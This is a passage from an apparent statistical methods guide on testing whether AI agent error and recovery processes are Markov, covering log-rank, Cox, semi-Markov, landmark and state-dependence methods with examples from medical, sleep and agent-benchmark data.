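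When subjects have only a few events each, a measured covariate whose effect fades over time can look like frailty. Balan and Putter (2019) found this in *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, using simulated data with a fading effect and no frailty. The same could happen with agents if a newer model makes fewer errors early in a run but loses its advantage later.

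### Grouping runs by an earlier state

Titman and Putter's test starts from a direct consequence of the Markov assumption. Among the runs that are on track at step 31, some were on track at step 20 and others were in the error state. If the process is Markov, the two groups have the same chance of entering the error state next, and the same holds at every later step.

The log-rank test, a standard way to compare hazards between two groups, can check this. Choose an earlier time s and a state j, and let gᵢ be 1 if run i was in state j at time s and 0 otherwise. For moves from l to m after s, the statistic is

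U(s) = Σ [gᵢ − ḡ(t)]

The sum has one term for each move. In that term, i is the run that moved, t is the time of the move, and ḡ(t) is the share of runs at risk at t that had been in state j at time s. U(s) is thus the observed number of moves by the group minus the number expected if its hazard were no different. Its variance is approximately

V(s) = Σ ḡ(t) [1 − ḡ(t)]

Suppose runs make 60 moves into the error state after step 20, and those that were in error at step 20 always make up a quarter of the on-track runs at risk. The expected number of moves by this group is 15, with variance 60 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 11.25. If the group actually made 24 of the moves, then U(s)/√V(s) = 9/3.35 = 2.7, which gives p = 0.007. A hazard that rises over the run would not produce this result, because the test compares runs at the same step.

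The choice of s = 20 is arbitrary, so Titman and Putter repeat the calculation over a grid of values and summarize the results by their mean or maximum absolute size. The usual normal or chi-squared tables do not apply to such a summary. The statistics for s = 20 and s = 21 use nearly the same moves and groups, so they are highly correlated.

They get the null distribution from a wild bootstrap, which works as follows:

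1. Calculate each move's contribution gᵢ − ḡ(t) for every s on the grid. In the example it is 0.75 if the run belongs to the group and −0.25 if it doesn't.
2. Draw a random multiplier with mean 0 and variance 1 for each move, and use the same multiplier at every s.
3. Add up the multiplied contributions to get an artificial U(s), standardize it, and calculate the same mean or maximum as for the real data.
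4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and calculate the p-value as in the parametric bootstrap.

The random multipliers cancel any systematic tendency for one group to move more often, while the contributions preserve the size of the chance variation. Using the same multiplier for a move across the grid also preserves the correlation between neighboring values of s. The multipliers are usually Poisson counts with mean 1, minus 1, because these work better than normal ones in small samples. The method can still be inaccurate when there are few events. *The Wild Bootstrap for Multivariate Nelson-Aalen Estimators* (2016) used it for confidence bands. In the paper's simulations, the log-transformed bands had roughly the right coverage except for a transition with only 17 events on average.

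The statistic becomes unstable at values of s where nearly every run is in the same state or few later moves remain. Titman and Putter either leave those times out or give them less weight. Agents normally start on track, so this problem is likely early in a run. In the earlier two-state chain, 11% of runs are in error at a typical step. With groups that uneven, the log-rank test needs about two and a half times as many later moves as with equal groups.

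### Which test detects which kind of memory

Titman and Putter simulated a model with the states healthy, ill and dead, in which ill subjects could recover. Most of the hazards changed over time. Each data set had 100 subjects, half of them healthy at the start and half ill, who were censored at random times between 5 and 25. They generated 5,000 data sets for each scenario. The table gives the share in which each test rejected the Markov assumption at the 5% level, with the log-rank results for all transitions weighted equally.

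| How the simulated process behaved | Cox, time of entry | Commenges-Andersen | Log-rank, mean | Log-rank, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Semi-Markov: hazards depended on time in the present state | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Frailty raised all hazards | 0.87 | >0.99 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Frailty raised the other hazards but lowered recovery | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
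| Hazards depended on the length of the previous stay | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Hazards depended on the state at time 3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

No test did well in every scenario. The Cox test was the best at detecting semi-Markov behavior, as its formula would suggest. The Commenges-Andersen test almost always detected a frailty that raised all hazards, but it had almost no power against semi-Markov behavior, which leaves a subject's successive stays independent of one another. Only the log-rank tests detected dependence on the state at time 3. Their maximum version reached a power of 0.73 when Titman and Putter gave more weight to the more common transitions.

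The frailty rows are relevant to agents because a hard task probably makes errors more frequent and recovery slower. A run on such a task has more errors and fewer recoveries than expected, so its deviations partly cancel when the Commenges-Andersen test adds them up. Leaving out the recovery transition raised the test's power from 0.24 to 0.70. For agents, it would make sense to test transitions to error and to failure together, without recoveries.

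The Cox test's 0.87 comes from a scenario in which the hazard did not depend on the time of entry. A subject with a high frailty moves often, so at any moment it has probably entered its present state recently and will probably leave it soon. Late entry is therefore associated with a high hazard. A significant θ is evidence against the Markov assumption, but it doesn't establish that time in the state is the reason.

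Titman and Putter also simulated 500 subjects, but they shrank most of the departures by a factor of √5 to keep the power similar, so the table doesn't show how much larger samples would help. Their scaling follows the general rule that detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many subjects. A test on a hundred runs can therefore find strong memory of the kind it is sensitive to, but it could easily miss a modest increase in risk.

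Titman and Putter recommend a weighted log-rank test that combines all the possible earlier states for researchers who don't know what kind of memory to expect. They apply it to each transition separately and correct for the number of transitions tested. Testing transitions separately shows which ones depend on more than the current state. In one analysis of Norwegian records on sick leave, disability and work, *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* (2020) reports p-values below 0.001 for six of eight transitions, but 0.07 and 0.21 for the other two. For agents, recovery might similarly depend on history while the chance of a new error does not, or the reverse.

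### Memory beyond frailty in a sleep study

Titman and Putter applied the tests to sleep recordings from 70 people. The recordings list each person's state (awake, REM sleep or non-REM sleep) every 30 seconds from first falling asleep to finally waking up. They contain 4,637 transitions, or about 66 per person. People differ greatly in how they sleep, and the Commenges-Andersen test confirmed this (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵).

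To test whether any memory remained after accounting for these differences, Titman and Putter estimated a separate frailty for each person and each type of transition, 420 in all. They then included these estimates in the expected counts and repeated the log-rank tests.

The Markov assumption still failed. For the move from awake to non-REM sleep, every version of the test gave a p-value of 0.025 or less. The pattern over s suggested that being awake at some point more than six hours after falling asleep affected how easily people later went back to sleep, but that being awake earlier in the night did not. For the move from non-REM sleep to awake, the overall p-value was 0.001 with the maximum as the summary but 0.13 with the weighted mean, because the departures from the Markov assumption came near the end of the night, when the weights were close to zero.

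This is fairly strong evidence of memory beyond stable differences between sleepers. In simulations, plugging in estimated frailties made the test less likely to reject, so that shortcut is unlikely to explain the result. Titman and Putter acknowledge that the frailty model was a simplification. It treated a person's six frailties as independent, although some of the estimates were clearly correlated.

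Few agent traces could support the same analysis. A run with two errors contains almost no information about its own error rate, let alone separate rates for error and recovery. If a team has many runs on each task, it can estimate a frailty for each task instead, but this leaves out differences between runs on the same task.

### Counting earlier visits to the error state

Titman and Putter mention that the number of previous visits to a state could replace the time of entry in the Cox model, but they only study the time of entry. They add that choosing the right summary of the past is difficult without knowledge of the process. For agents, the self-conditioning hypothesis suggests using the number of mistakes in the model's context, which is a more specific covariate than any they tested.

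Earlier visits to the error state are easy to count, but a visit with ten wrong steps counts the same as a visit with one. The number of wrong steps may be a better measure where the labels allow it. Some agent software deletes or summarizes old steps. Mistakes that are no longer in the context can't cause self-conditioning, so the count should leave them out.

The log-rank test can also be adapted, because its logic works for any grouping that is fixed by time s. Runs could be grouped by whether they had repaired at least two errors by step s, instead of by their state at that step. An on-track run with no repairs and an on-track run with five would then be in different groups, whereas the original test would put them in the same one.

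Agent traces also have many errors at the same step, a kind of tie that medical records mostly lack. In 1,000 traces, there might be 50 errors at step 12 alone. The basic Cox model treats time as continuous and assumes that no two events coincide. Software can handle ties approximately, but the most common approximation pulls the estimated effect towards zero. A discrete-time model avoids the problem by using steps as the units of time.

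Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted such a model to 84,540 agent runs. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent chose between taking a small reward, which ended the run, and waiting for a larger one. The data had one row per run and step, with outcome 1 if the agent took the small reward and 0 if it waited. Runs that lasted all 20 steps were censored. They used ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for each step, which lets the baseline hazard take any shape. Telling the agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of taking the small reward by 8.65 compared with telling it to act as an adult. Their model did not test the Markov assumption, because it did not include the agent's history and a run could have only one event.

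Adding a history covariate turns the same regression into one. For runs that are on track at step t, the model is

logit P(error state at t + 1) = aₜ + θ rₜ

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, aₜ is the intercept for step t, and rₜ is the number of errors repaired so far. Consider a run with the states OOEEOOEOO, where O is on track and E is the error state, that stops at a nine-step limit. It supplies five rows:

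| Step | Entered present state at | Errors repaired so far | Error state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Step 9 has no row because its next state is unknown. Steps 3, 4 and 7 go into a separate regression for recovery. If runs can also finish or fail, a multinomial version of the model covers all possible next states at once.

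Under the Markov assumption θ is zero, even if the intercepts rise steeply. In the earlier chain where the chance of an error goes from 0.05 to 0.12 after two repairs, the odds ratio between the two groups is 2.6, slightly more than the ratio of the probabilities, 2.4. A single θ would fit that jump poorly because it multiplies the odds by the same factor for each repair. Separate categories for zero, one, and two or more repairs let that factor vary. Long runs may need one intercept per window of a few steps instead of one per step, but if the windows are too wide, drift in the error rate within a window can look like an effect of earlier errors.

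As with the transition counts, a positive θ could reflect harder tasks instead of self-conditioning. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 agent traces, controlling for task difficulty reversed the usual link between longer runs and failure, according to *Failure as a Process* (2026).

### What the R packages compute

Free R packages implement all three tests that Titman and Putter compared. In the package mstate, the function MarkovTest runs the log-rank test for one transition at a time. According to the R Documentation page *Log-rank based test for the validity of the Markov assumption*, the user supplies the grid of earlier times, and the function runs 1,000 wild-bootstrap repetitions with Poisson multipliers by default. It returns a p-value for each possible earlier state, an overall p-value, and the statistic at every point of the grid, which can be more useful than the p-values.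 For example, runs can be grouped by whether they were in the transition's starting state at each earlier time. If the statistic then keeps the same sign over most of the grid, the hazard may depend on time spent in that state. A departure over only part of the grid suggests a more local effect.

Soutinho and Meira-Machado's package, markovMSM, has three test functions. PHM.test fits the Cox model with time in the previous state as the covariate, LR.test runs the log-rank test, and AUC.test compares the area under transition-probability curves estimated with and without the Markov assumption. The global version of AUC.test averages the p-values from neighboring time points and returns the smallest average, which doesn't guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate.

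These functions need one row for each possible move from each stay in a state. The package's conversion tool, prepMSM, takes a table with a single time for each state, so it can't represent a run that visits the error state more than once. A team would have to build the rows directly from its traces. PHM.test has no option for the number of earlier visits, but R's ordinary Cox and logistic regression functions can include it as a covariate.

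The Commenges-Andersen test is in a separate package, frailtyEM. According to the R Documentation page *ca_test*, it takes a fitted Cox model and a variable identifying the groups, which could be runs or tasks. A comment in the source code, *ca test fit*, describes the function as the original test "with a few adjustments to make it work with recurrent events data (?)". Because this leaves it uncertain whether the test handles repeated errors within a run, a team should first try it on simulated traces without frailty and check that it rejects about 5% of the time.

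## Semi-Markov models: when recovery depends on time already spent in error

If recovery becomes less likely the longer an error lasts, a Markov chain with a single recovery probability will understate how often an agent gets stuck. The simplest alternative is a semi-Markov model, in which the chance of leaving a state depends on how long the agent has been in it.

### The embedded chain and the length of each stay

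Asanjarani, Liquet and Nazarathy (2020), in *Estimation of Semi-Markov Multi-state Models*, build the model from two parts. The first part, the embedded chain, is the order in which a run visits its states, regardless of how long each visit lasts. In the flight search that Duan and colleagues describe, the order is on track, error, on track. The second part is a probability distribution for the length of each stay. The flight search stays on track for two steps, in error for five, and then on track again for an unknown number. The embedded chain must be Markov, but the stays can have any distribution. Time in a state is counted from zero whenever the run enters a new state.

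Write qᵢⱼ for the chance that the state after i is j. Let fᵢⱼ(d) be the chance that a stay in i that ends with a move to j lasts exactly d steps, and Sᵢ(d) the chance that any stay in i lasts at least d steps. A run in its d-th step in state i then moves to j with probability

hᵢⱼ(d) = qᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(d) / Sᵢ(d)

Asanjarani and colleagues use the continuous-time version of this formula. They find it more efficient to estimate the left-hand side directly, because doing so takes fewer parameters and lets the researcher fit each type of move separately.

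The distinction matters when an error can end in more than one way. In an invented example, 80% of errors end in recovery and 20% in failure. At each step, an error that will end in recovery has a 0.5 chance of ending, and one that will end in failure has a 0.1 chance. Although both chances are constant, the chance that an open error recovers falls from 0.40 at the first step to about 0.006 at the eleventh, because nearly all the errors still open by then will end in failure. Asanjarani and colleagues show that constant rates towards each destination give constant transition chances only if the rates are equal.

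### Clocks that start with the run and clocks that reset

Costa and Gerstung (2022), in *The R package ebmstate for disease progression analysis*, contrast two kinds of multi-state Cox model. In a clock-forward model, the baseline hazard depends on the time t since the start. In a clock-reset model, it depends on the time s since the patient entered the present state. With covariates z, the two hazards are

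clock-forward: αᵢⱼ(t) = α⁰ᵢⱼ(t) exp(βᵢⱼz)

clock-reset: λᵢⱼ(s) = λ⁰ᵢⱼ(s) exp(βᵢⱼz)

The clock-forward model is Markov, although its transition rates can change over time, and the clock-reset model is semi-Markov. Costa and Gerstung consider the reset clock sensible for some cancers in complete remission, where the risk may depend on how long the remission has lasted rather than on the time since diagnosis.

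A model of an agent might need a different clock for each transition. The chance of a new error could rise with the step number as the context grows, while the chance of recovery depends on how long ago the error began. Forecasting is harder with a clock-reset model, because the R package mstate has to simulate runs, whereas software can forecast from a clock-forward model by multiplying the transition tables of successive steps. Costa and Gerstung offer a faster method for clock-reset models, but it allows only one route to each state, so it can't model agents that get back on track after an error.

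### Equal averages, different tails

In a time-homogeneous Markov chain, a run in state i has the same chance of staying, pᵢᵢ, at every step. The length of a stay therefore has a geometric distribution:

P(stay = d) = pᵢᵢ^(d−1) (1 − pᵢᵢ)

Its mean is 1 / (1 − pᵢᵢ), so the mean fixes the whole distribution, including the share of very long stays.

Two agents can both have errors that last four steps on average but differ in when they recover. The first has a 0.25 chance of recovering at every step. The second has a 0.5 chance at each of the first two steps and a 0.1 chance at every step after that, so its mean error duration is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25/0.1 = 4 steps.

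| Errors that last longer than | Constant chance of 0.25 | 0.5 for two steps, then 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 56% | 25% |
| 5 steps | 24% | 18% |
| 10 steps | 5.6% | 10.8% |
| 20 steps | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| 50 steps | 0.00006% | 0.16% |

An ordinary transition table gives both agents a recovery probability of 0.25 per step, because both recover once for every four steps they spend in error. But out of 1,000 errors, the first agent would still be in error after 20 steps in about 3 cases and the second in about 38. A team that interrupts runs after 20 steps in error would interrupt the second agent roughly twelve times as often as the table implies.

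### Testing for geometric stays

*Analysis of sojourn time distributions for semi-Markov models*, a 2022 report, describes a stay by the chance of remaining one more step, as a function of the steps so far. If this chance is constant, the stay is geometric. The most direct test is therefore a table of recovery rates by time already spent in error. For 200 errors made by the second agent, it might look like this:

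| Step within the error | Steps observed | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 3–5 | 135 | 14 | 10% |
| 6–10 | 146 | 15 | 10% |
| 11–20 | 136 | 14 | 10% |

The likelihood-ratio test for transition counts also applies here. Testing against a single recovery rate of 193/717 for all five rows gives a G² of 143 on four degrees of freedom. With a fifth as many errors in the same proportions, G² would still be 28, which would occur by chance in about one in 100,000 samples.

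Errors that never end in recovery must stay in the table for as long as they appear in the trace, because leaving them out can be very misleading. In the computer-use traces of Duan and colleagues, 54.8% of errors ended in recovery, and the median recovery took two steps. So roughly 27% of all errors were over within two steps, which implies a recovery chance of about 0.15 per step. If that chance were constant and the runs went on long enough, 80% of errors would end within ten steps. Unless many runs stopped soon after an error, the gap between 54.8% and 80% is further evidence, along with the 78-step recovery, against a single constant chance for all errors. The median recovery time alone is a poor measure of persistence. On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%, but the median recovery took two steps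 for every model.

A quicker test can miss the pattern. In *First and second order semi-Markov chains for wind speed modeling*, D'Amico, Petroni and Prattico (2012) test whether g(2) = g(1)(1 − g(1)), where g(d) is the share of stays that last exactly d steps. Geometric stays always satisfy this equation. They sorted about 230,000 wind measurements into seven speed classes and rejected geometric stays for 28 of the 42 possible moves between classes. The second agent, however, satisfies the equation, with g(1) = 0.5 and g(2) = 0.25, because the test covers only the first two steps and this agent's chance of recovery doesn't fall until the third.

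A Weibull curve uses all the durations and needs only two parameters. The chance that a stay lasts longer than d steps is

P(stay > d) = exp(−(d/c)^κ)

where c sets the scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the recovery chance is constant. It falls with time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. A curve that matches the second agent's values at 1 and 20 steps has a κ of about 0.52. A likelihood-ratio test of κ = 1 has one degree of freedom, so it needs less data than the table. However, a Weibull hazard can only rise or only fall. If an agent's recovery chance rises while it investigates a problem and then falls once it runs out of ideas, the best-fitting κ could be close to 1.

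A κ below 1 also doesn't prove that recovery becomes harder with time for any particular error. Easy errors end early, so the errors that remain are harder on average. The average recovery chance therefore falls over time even if each error's own chance is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the same objection to analyses of success rates across tasks of different lengths. Those analyses found Weibull shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models.

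### Agents stuck in loops

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had language models bet on football matches through a simulated Premier League season, which took 500 to 1,000 tool calls per run. In one run, Kimi K2.5 sent the same malformed shell command about 50 times in a row. The model wrote in its reasoning that the command kept returning nothing and that it should try again properly, then sent the identical command.

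With a constant recovery chance of 0.25 per step, an error would outlast 50 steps about once in 1.8 million cases. With the second agent's falling chance, this would happen about once in 630. Loops like this one are therefore strong evidence against a single moderate recovery chance for all errors, but weaker evidence that the chance falls over time. Grady and colleagues attribute the loop to a persistent inability to format tool calls once the context had grown long. If they are right, the error may have been almost impossible to repair from its first step.

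Some loops have no exit. In another of their runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost all its money and then kept checking the fixtures and its balance. The simulation moves to the next matchday only after the agent places a bet, which a bankrupt agent can't do. Such a run belongs in the failed state from the moment of bankruptcy. Labeling it as an error would add hundreds of steps without a recovery to the bottom rows of the duration table, making recovery appear to slow down for errors in general.

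An agent can also be stuck without detecting it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed information from a coworker in a simulated company but sent its question to the wrong person. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Frequent repetition is compatible with a Markov chain. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, reports that weaker models often fall into loops. Its loop-escape rate, defined as one minus the rate of identical repetition, was 35.7%. If a model repeated a failed call with a constant probability of 64.3%, it would produce many short loops, but fewer than 2% of its runs of identical calls would reach ten. Loop lengths are therefore more informative than the overall repetition rate about whether recovery depends on time already spent in error.

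### Splitting the error state into phases

If the duration table shows a clear pattern, splitting the error state can often restore the Markov property. The second agent needs only three error states, for the first step in error, the second step, and any later step, with recovery chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. All the Markov calculations then apply again.

*Stable and practical semi-Markov modelling of intermittently-observed data* (2025) models a stay in a state as a sequence of hidden phases, each with its own constant rate of leaving. Adding phases allows a more flexible distribution of how long the stay lasts. For an agent in error, the first phase might be active troubleshooting and the second a loop. The fitted phases need not correspond to anything real, but they suggest what to look for in the traces.

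### The past that a semi-Markov model forgets

In a semi-Markov model, what happened before a run entered its current state has no effect on what happens next. A run that has just repaired its first error and one that has just repaired its sixth therefore have the same probabilities for everything that follows. The model can represent an agent that gets stuck in an error, but not one that becomes more error-prone with each error it repairs.

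Worse, it can make the second pattern look like the first. In the earlier chain, the chance of a new error rises from 0.05 to 0.12 after two repairs. If we pool two on-track stays from before the change for every five from after it, the chance of an error is 0.100 at the first step of a stay and 0.075 after 20 steps, because the longest stays mostly come from before the change. A duration table would therefore make agents appear safer the longer they stay on track, even though the chance of an error is constant within each stay.

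In D'Amico and colleagues' second-order model, transitions also depend on the previous state and how long it lasted. This model reproduced the persistence of wind speeds better than a first-order model. In the four-state agent model, every on-track stay after the first follows an error, so the extra information is how long that error lasted. This would help if long errors leave more damage in the context than short ones, but it still leaves out the number of earlier errors.

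Including that number in the state solves the problem, as it did in the earlier chain, but adds probabilities to estimate. Costa and Gerstung use fewer parameters in their model of patients who may receive a transplant. They include the transplant in the patient's state but have it multiply the existing death hazard by a constant, which adds only one parameter. The same approach would be useful when few runs have many repaired errors.

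### Several time scales at once

A hazard can also depend on several clocks together. Broomfield, Weibull and Crowther (2021), in *Assessing and relaxing the Markov assumption in the illness-death model*, let the death rate after a relapse depend on the time since the start t, the time of relapse tₗ, and the time since relapse t − tₗ. Without covariates, their hazard is

h(t, tₗ) = λγ t^(γ−1) exp(δ₁tₗ + δ₂(t − tₗ))

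They simulated 1,000 data sets of 2,000 patients for each kind of dependence and fitted models with and without the extra clocks. When the death rate depended on the time since relapse as well as the time since the start, a model that left out the time since relapse estimated a baseline of 87 deaths per 1,000 person-years instead of the true 100. Its estimates of the probabilities of being well, ill or dead after five years were still close to correct.

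In data on 2,982 breast cancer patients, Broomfield and colleagues estimated that the death rate after relapse was about 10% lower for each additional year before the relapse and about 1% higher for each year since it. They could estimate both effects because they assumed a Weibull baseline. The Cox test lets the baseline take any shape, so it can estimate only the difference between the two effects.

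The number of repaired errors is easier to separate, because runs at the same step with equally old errors can have different counts. For runs in the error state at step t, the earlier logistic regression becomes

logit P(on track at t + 1) = aₜ + b_d + θrₜ

Here d is the number of steps the current error has lasted, and rₜ is the number of errors repaired before it. If the b values differ, recovery depends on how long the error has lasted. If θ is negative, recovery becomes less likely as repaired errors accumulate. As before, hard tasks could produce either pattern.

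### Landmark estimates without the Markov assumption

An operator who sees an agent in error at step 50 may only want to know the chance that it will be in error at step 60, whether or not it recovers in between.

The usual Aalen-Johansen estimator makes a transition table for each step from all the runs and multiplies the tables together. It gives correct state probabilities from the start of the run even when the Markov assumption fails. Without censoring, this follows from counting runs, since the number in a state at the next step is the number there now, plus arrivals, minus departures. But the estimator's predictions can be badly wrong for runs in a particular state at, say, step 50, because it applies the average recovery chance to them at every later step.

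*Non-parametric estimation of transition probabilities in non-Markov multi-state models* (Putter and Spitoni, 2018) fixes this by selecting the runs that are in the state of interest at a chosen time, called the landmark, and applying the estimator only to those runs. If no run is censored before step 60, the result is the share of the selected runs in each state at step 60.

The difference can be large for the second agent. We assume it has a 0.05 chance of a new error at each on-track step, and ignore finishing and failing. If the agent is in error at a step late in a long run, the ordinary estimator would put its chance of being in error ten steps later at 19%. The true chance is 35%, because most runs that are in error at a given moment have been stuck for a while.

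The 35% is an average. The figure is 21% for an error in its first step and 41% for one that has reached its third. Putter and Spitoni advise using the time of entry whenever it is available and known to matter. They recommend the landmark estimate when that time isn't available, when the researcher wants the average, or when nobody knows how the past matters.

The landmark estimate is less precise because it uses fewer runs. This agent is in error at about one step in six, so 400 traces would supply only about 67 runs, and the 95% interval around 35% would be roughly 23% to 46%. Using only errors in their first step would leave about 17 runs.

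*A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* keeps more of the data by applying the landmark restriction only to transitions that fail a Markov test. For the second agent, the chance of a new error is the same for every on-track run, so we could estimate it from all 400 traces and use the 67 landmark runs only for recovery. The method is at least as precise as the full landmark estimate, but it can introduce bias. With few traces, the test may lack the power to detect that a transition depends on history, and the estimator would then pool runs that should be kept separate.

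## Differences between tasks that look like memory

Most of the tests described so far can reject the Markov assumption because some tasks are harder than others, even if earlier errors have no effect on later ones.

### A mixture with no memory

Suppose half of a team's runs are on easy tasks, where 2% of steps are errors, and half are on hard tasks, where 20% are. Steps within a run are independent. For simplicity, a mistake affects only its own step, so the present state is whether the latest step was right or wrong.

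In a run with error rate p, two steps in a row are both errors with probability p². Averaging over the two kinds of task gives the pooled rates:

P(error after an error) = E[p²] / E[p] = (0.0004 + 0.04) / (0.02 + 0.20) = 18.4%

P(error after a correct step) = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = (0.0196 + 0.16) / (0.98 + 0.80) = 10.1%

The gap arises because 91% of all errors occur on hard tasks, compared with 45% of all correct steps.

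A first-order Markov chain could reproduce these two rates, but its chance of an error after a correct step wouldn't depend on the step before that. Here, the chance is 18.0% if the earlier step was an error and 9.2% if it wasn't. With 100 runs of 50 steps, the G² for this comparison would be about 30 on one degree of freedom, so the test would decisively reject the Markov assumption.

Counting earlier errors makes the illusion stronger. These are the chances of an error at step 11:

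| Errors in the first 10 steps | Share of these runs on hard tasks | Chance of an error at step 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 62% | 13.1% |
| 2 or more | 97% | 19.5% |

Cumulative self-conditioning would produce this pattern. Comparing runs at the same step doesn't help, since every run in the table is already at step 11.

The mixture also makes agents seem to improve. The hazard of a first error at step t is

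h(t) = (0.02 × 0.98^(t−1) + 0.20 × 0.80^(t−1)) / (0.98^(t−1) + 0.80^(t−1))

The hazard of a first error falls from 11% at step 1 to 4.5% at step 10 and 2.4% at step 20. By step 20, 68% of the easy runs but only 1.4% of the hard ones are still free of errors, so the hazard is close to the easy tasks' 2%. An analyst could wrongly conclude from these traces that errors cause more errors, or that agents become more reliable as they go.

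### Heterogeneity and state dependence

Economists face the same problem with unemployment, because people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. Under true state dependence, being unemployed changes a person's later chances of unemployment, so an otherwise identical person who had not been unemployed would have different chances. Under heterogeneity, people differ in some lasting, unmeasured way, and past unemployment is only evidence of that difference. Heckman calls the resulting pattern spurious state dependence.

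The distinction matters for policy because, if unemployment itself damages later prospects, preventing a short spell has lasting benefits. Self-conditioning is a form of true state dependence, so if it is strong, removing mistakes from an agent's context should reduce later errors, but this would achieve nothing if hard tasks explain the whole pattern.

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Applied to agents, each run has its own urn and draws a ball at every step, and a red ball means an error. Under heterogeneity, the mix of colors differs between runs but never changes within a run. Under state dependence, all runs start with the same mix, but drawing a red ball adds more red ones. In a milder version, drawing a black ball removes the extra red ones, so the added risk lasts only as long as the streak of errors.

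Errors can also cluster because a task's difficulty changes during a run. The urn would behave similarly if someone replaced some of the balls at random after each draw, regardless of the color drawn. Earlier draws would still help predict the next one, and recent draws would help more than old ones, but no draw would affect a later one. The same is true of errors in a task with easy and hard stretches. If a website is unreliable for ten steps, errors will bunch together there, and the run's overall error rate won't explain the bunching.

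Heckman's data on employment show how strong these differences can be. Of 198 married women aged 45 to 59, 87 did no paid work from 1968 to 1970 and 78 worked in all three years. The unmeasured influences on whether a woman worked had a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years, which suggests that they changed gradually. After Heckman allowed for these influences, past work still raised the chance of present work, so evidence of heterogeneity doesn't rule out state dependence. Models with poor controls, however, greatly overstated the effect of past work.

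### Ways to separate them

The simplest remedy is to run the same task many times and compare steps within each task. If tasks differ in difficulty but earlier errors have no effect on later ones, the error rate on any one task is the same after an error as after a correct step, so the apparent memory disappears. This makes 20 runs on each of 50 tasks more useful than one run on each of 1,000. Where runs follow similar paths, a team can also compare the same step across runs of a task, which controls for some steps being harder than others. Neither comparison controls for differences between runs, such as a poor plan chosen at step 2, which can make one run error-prone throughout.

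A regression can include the differences explicitly. Adding a term uₖ for task or run k to the earlier logistic model gives

logit P(error at t + 1) = aₜ + uₖ + θrₜ

where rₜ is again the number of earlier errors. Heckman shows that leaving out the individual intercept biases the estimated effect of the past upward, because the missing term is correlated with the past. The intercepts can be random draws from a distribution whose spread the model estimates, which requires less data but depends on the assumed distribution. Agent traces have an advantage here. Heckman had to predict how much the women had worked before the survey began, whereas most traces start at step 1, before any errors. The Commenges-Andersen test can detect such differences between runs, but it doesn't estimate θ.

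A conditional likelihood removes the run's error rate instead of estimating it. One can be built from four-step stretches that start with a correct step (C), end with an error (E) and have exactly one error in between, so that each stretch is either CCEE or CECE. If steps are independent with error rate p, both patterns have probability p²(1 − p)², so the two are equally common within any run, easy or hard. If an error instead multiplies the odds of an error at the next step by exp(θ), CCEE becomes exp(θ) times as common as CECE, whatever the run's own error rate. A team that found 90 stretches of CCEE and 60 of CECE would estimate an odds ratio of 90/60 = 1.5.

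The same method works for longer runs, comparing arrangements with the same first step, last step and number of errors. Exact tests that condition on transition counts use the same idea. Drift can still mislead, since a rising error rate makes an error at the third step more likely than one at the second. The mirror-image stretches provide a check because, without memory, a rising rate makes ECEC more likely than EECC by exactly the same factor as it makes CCEE more likely than CECE.

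The most direct remedy is to copy a partial trace, put a mistake into only one copy, and compare the error rates at the next step. The task is identical in both copies, so its difficulty can't explain a difference in error rates. This comparison also matches Heckman's definition of true state dependence.

### Averages that hide streaks

Someone who knows about the mixture problem might calculate the error rate after an error separately for each run and then average the results. In short runs, that average is biased in the opposite direction. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, demonstrate the bias with three flips of a fair coin. Of the eight possible sequences, six have at least one flip that follows a head:

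| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The average share is 2.5/6 = 5/12, although the coin lands heads half the time after a head, because every sequence gets the same weight. HHH has two flips after a head and HTT has only one, but each counts as one sequence. Pooling the flips from all the sequences first gives 4 heads out of 8, which is the right answer.

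Miller and Sanjurjo also prove that, in a run of n independent steps with a constant error rate, the expected difference between the error rate after an error and the rate after a non-error is −1/(n − 1), provided both rates can be calculated. This holds whatever the constant error rate is, and gives −5.3 percentage points for 20 steps and −1.0 for 100. The two biases can therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. For 20-step runs from the mixture above, the true effect of an error on the risk of another is zero, but pooling all the steps gives an apparent increase of 8.3 points, while averaging run by run gives an apparent decrease of 5.3.

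A 1985 basketball study by Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky made this mistake. They had 26 college players take up to 100 shots each. On average, players hit 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, and the researchers concluded that streak shooting was an illusion. But for a player with a constant 50% chance of hitting, the expected difference between these two percentages over 100 shots is −8 points, not zero. After Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias using each player's shooting percentage, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13 (p < 0.01).

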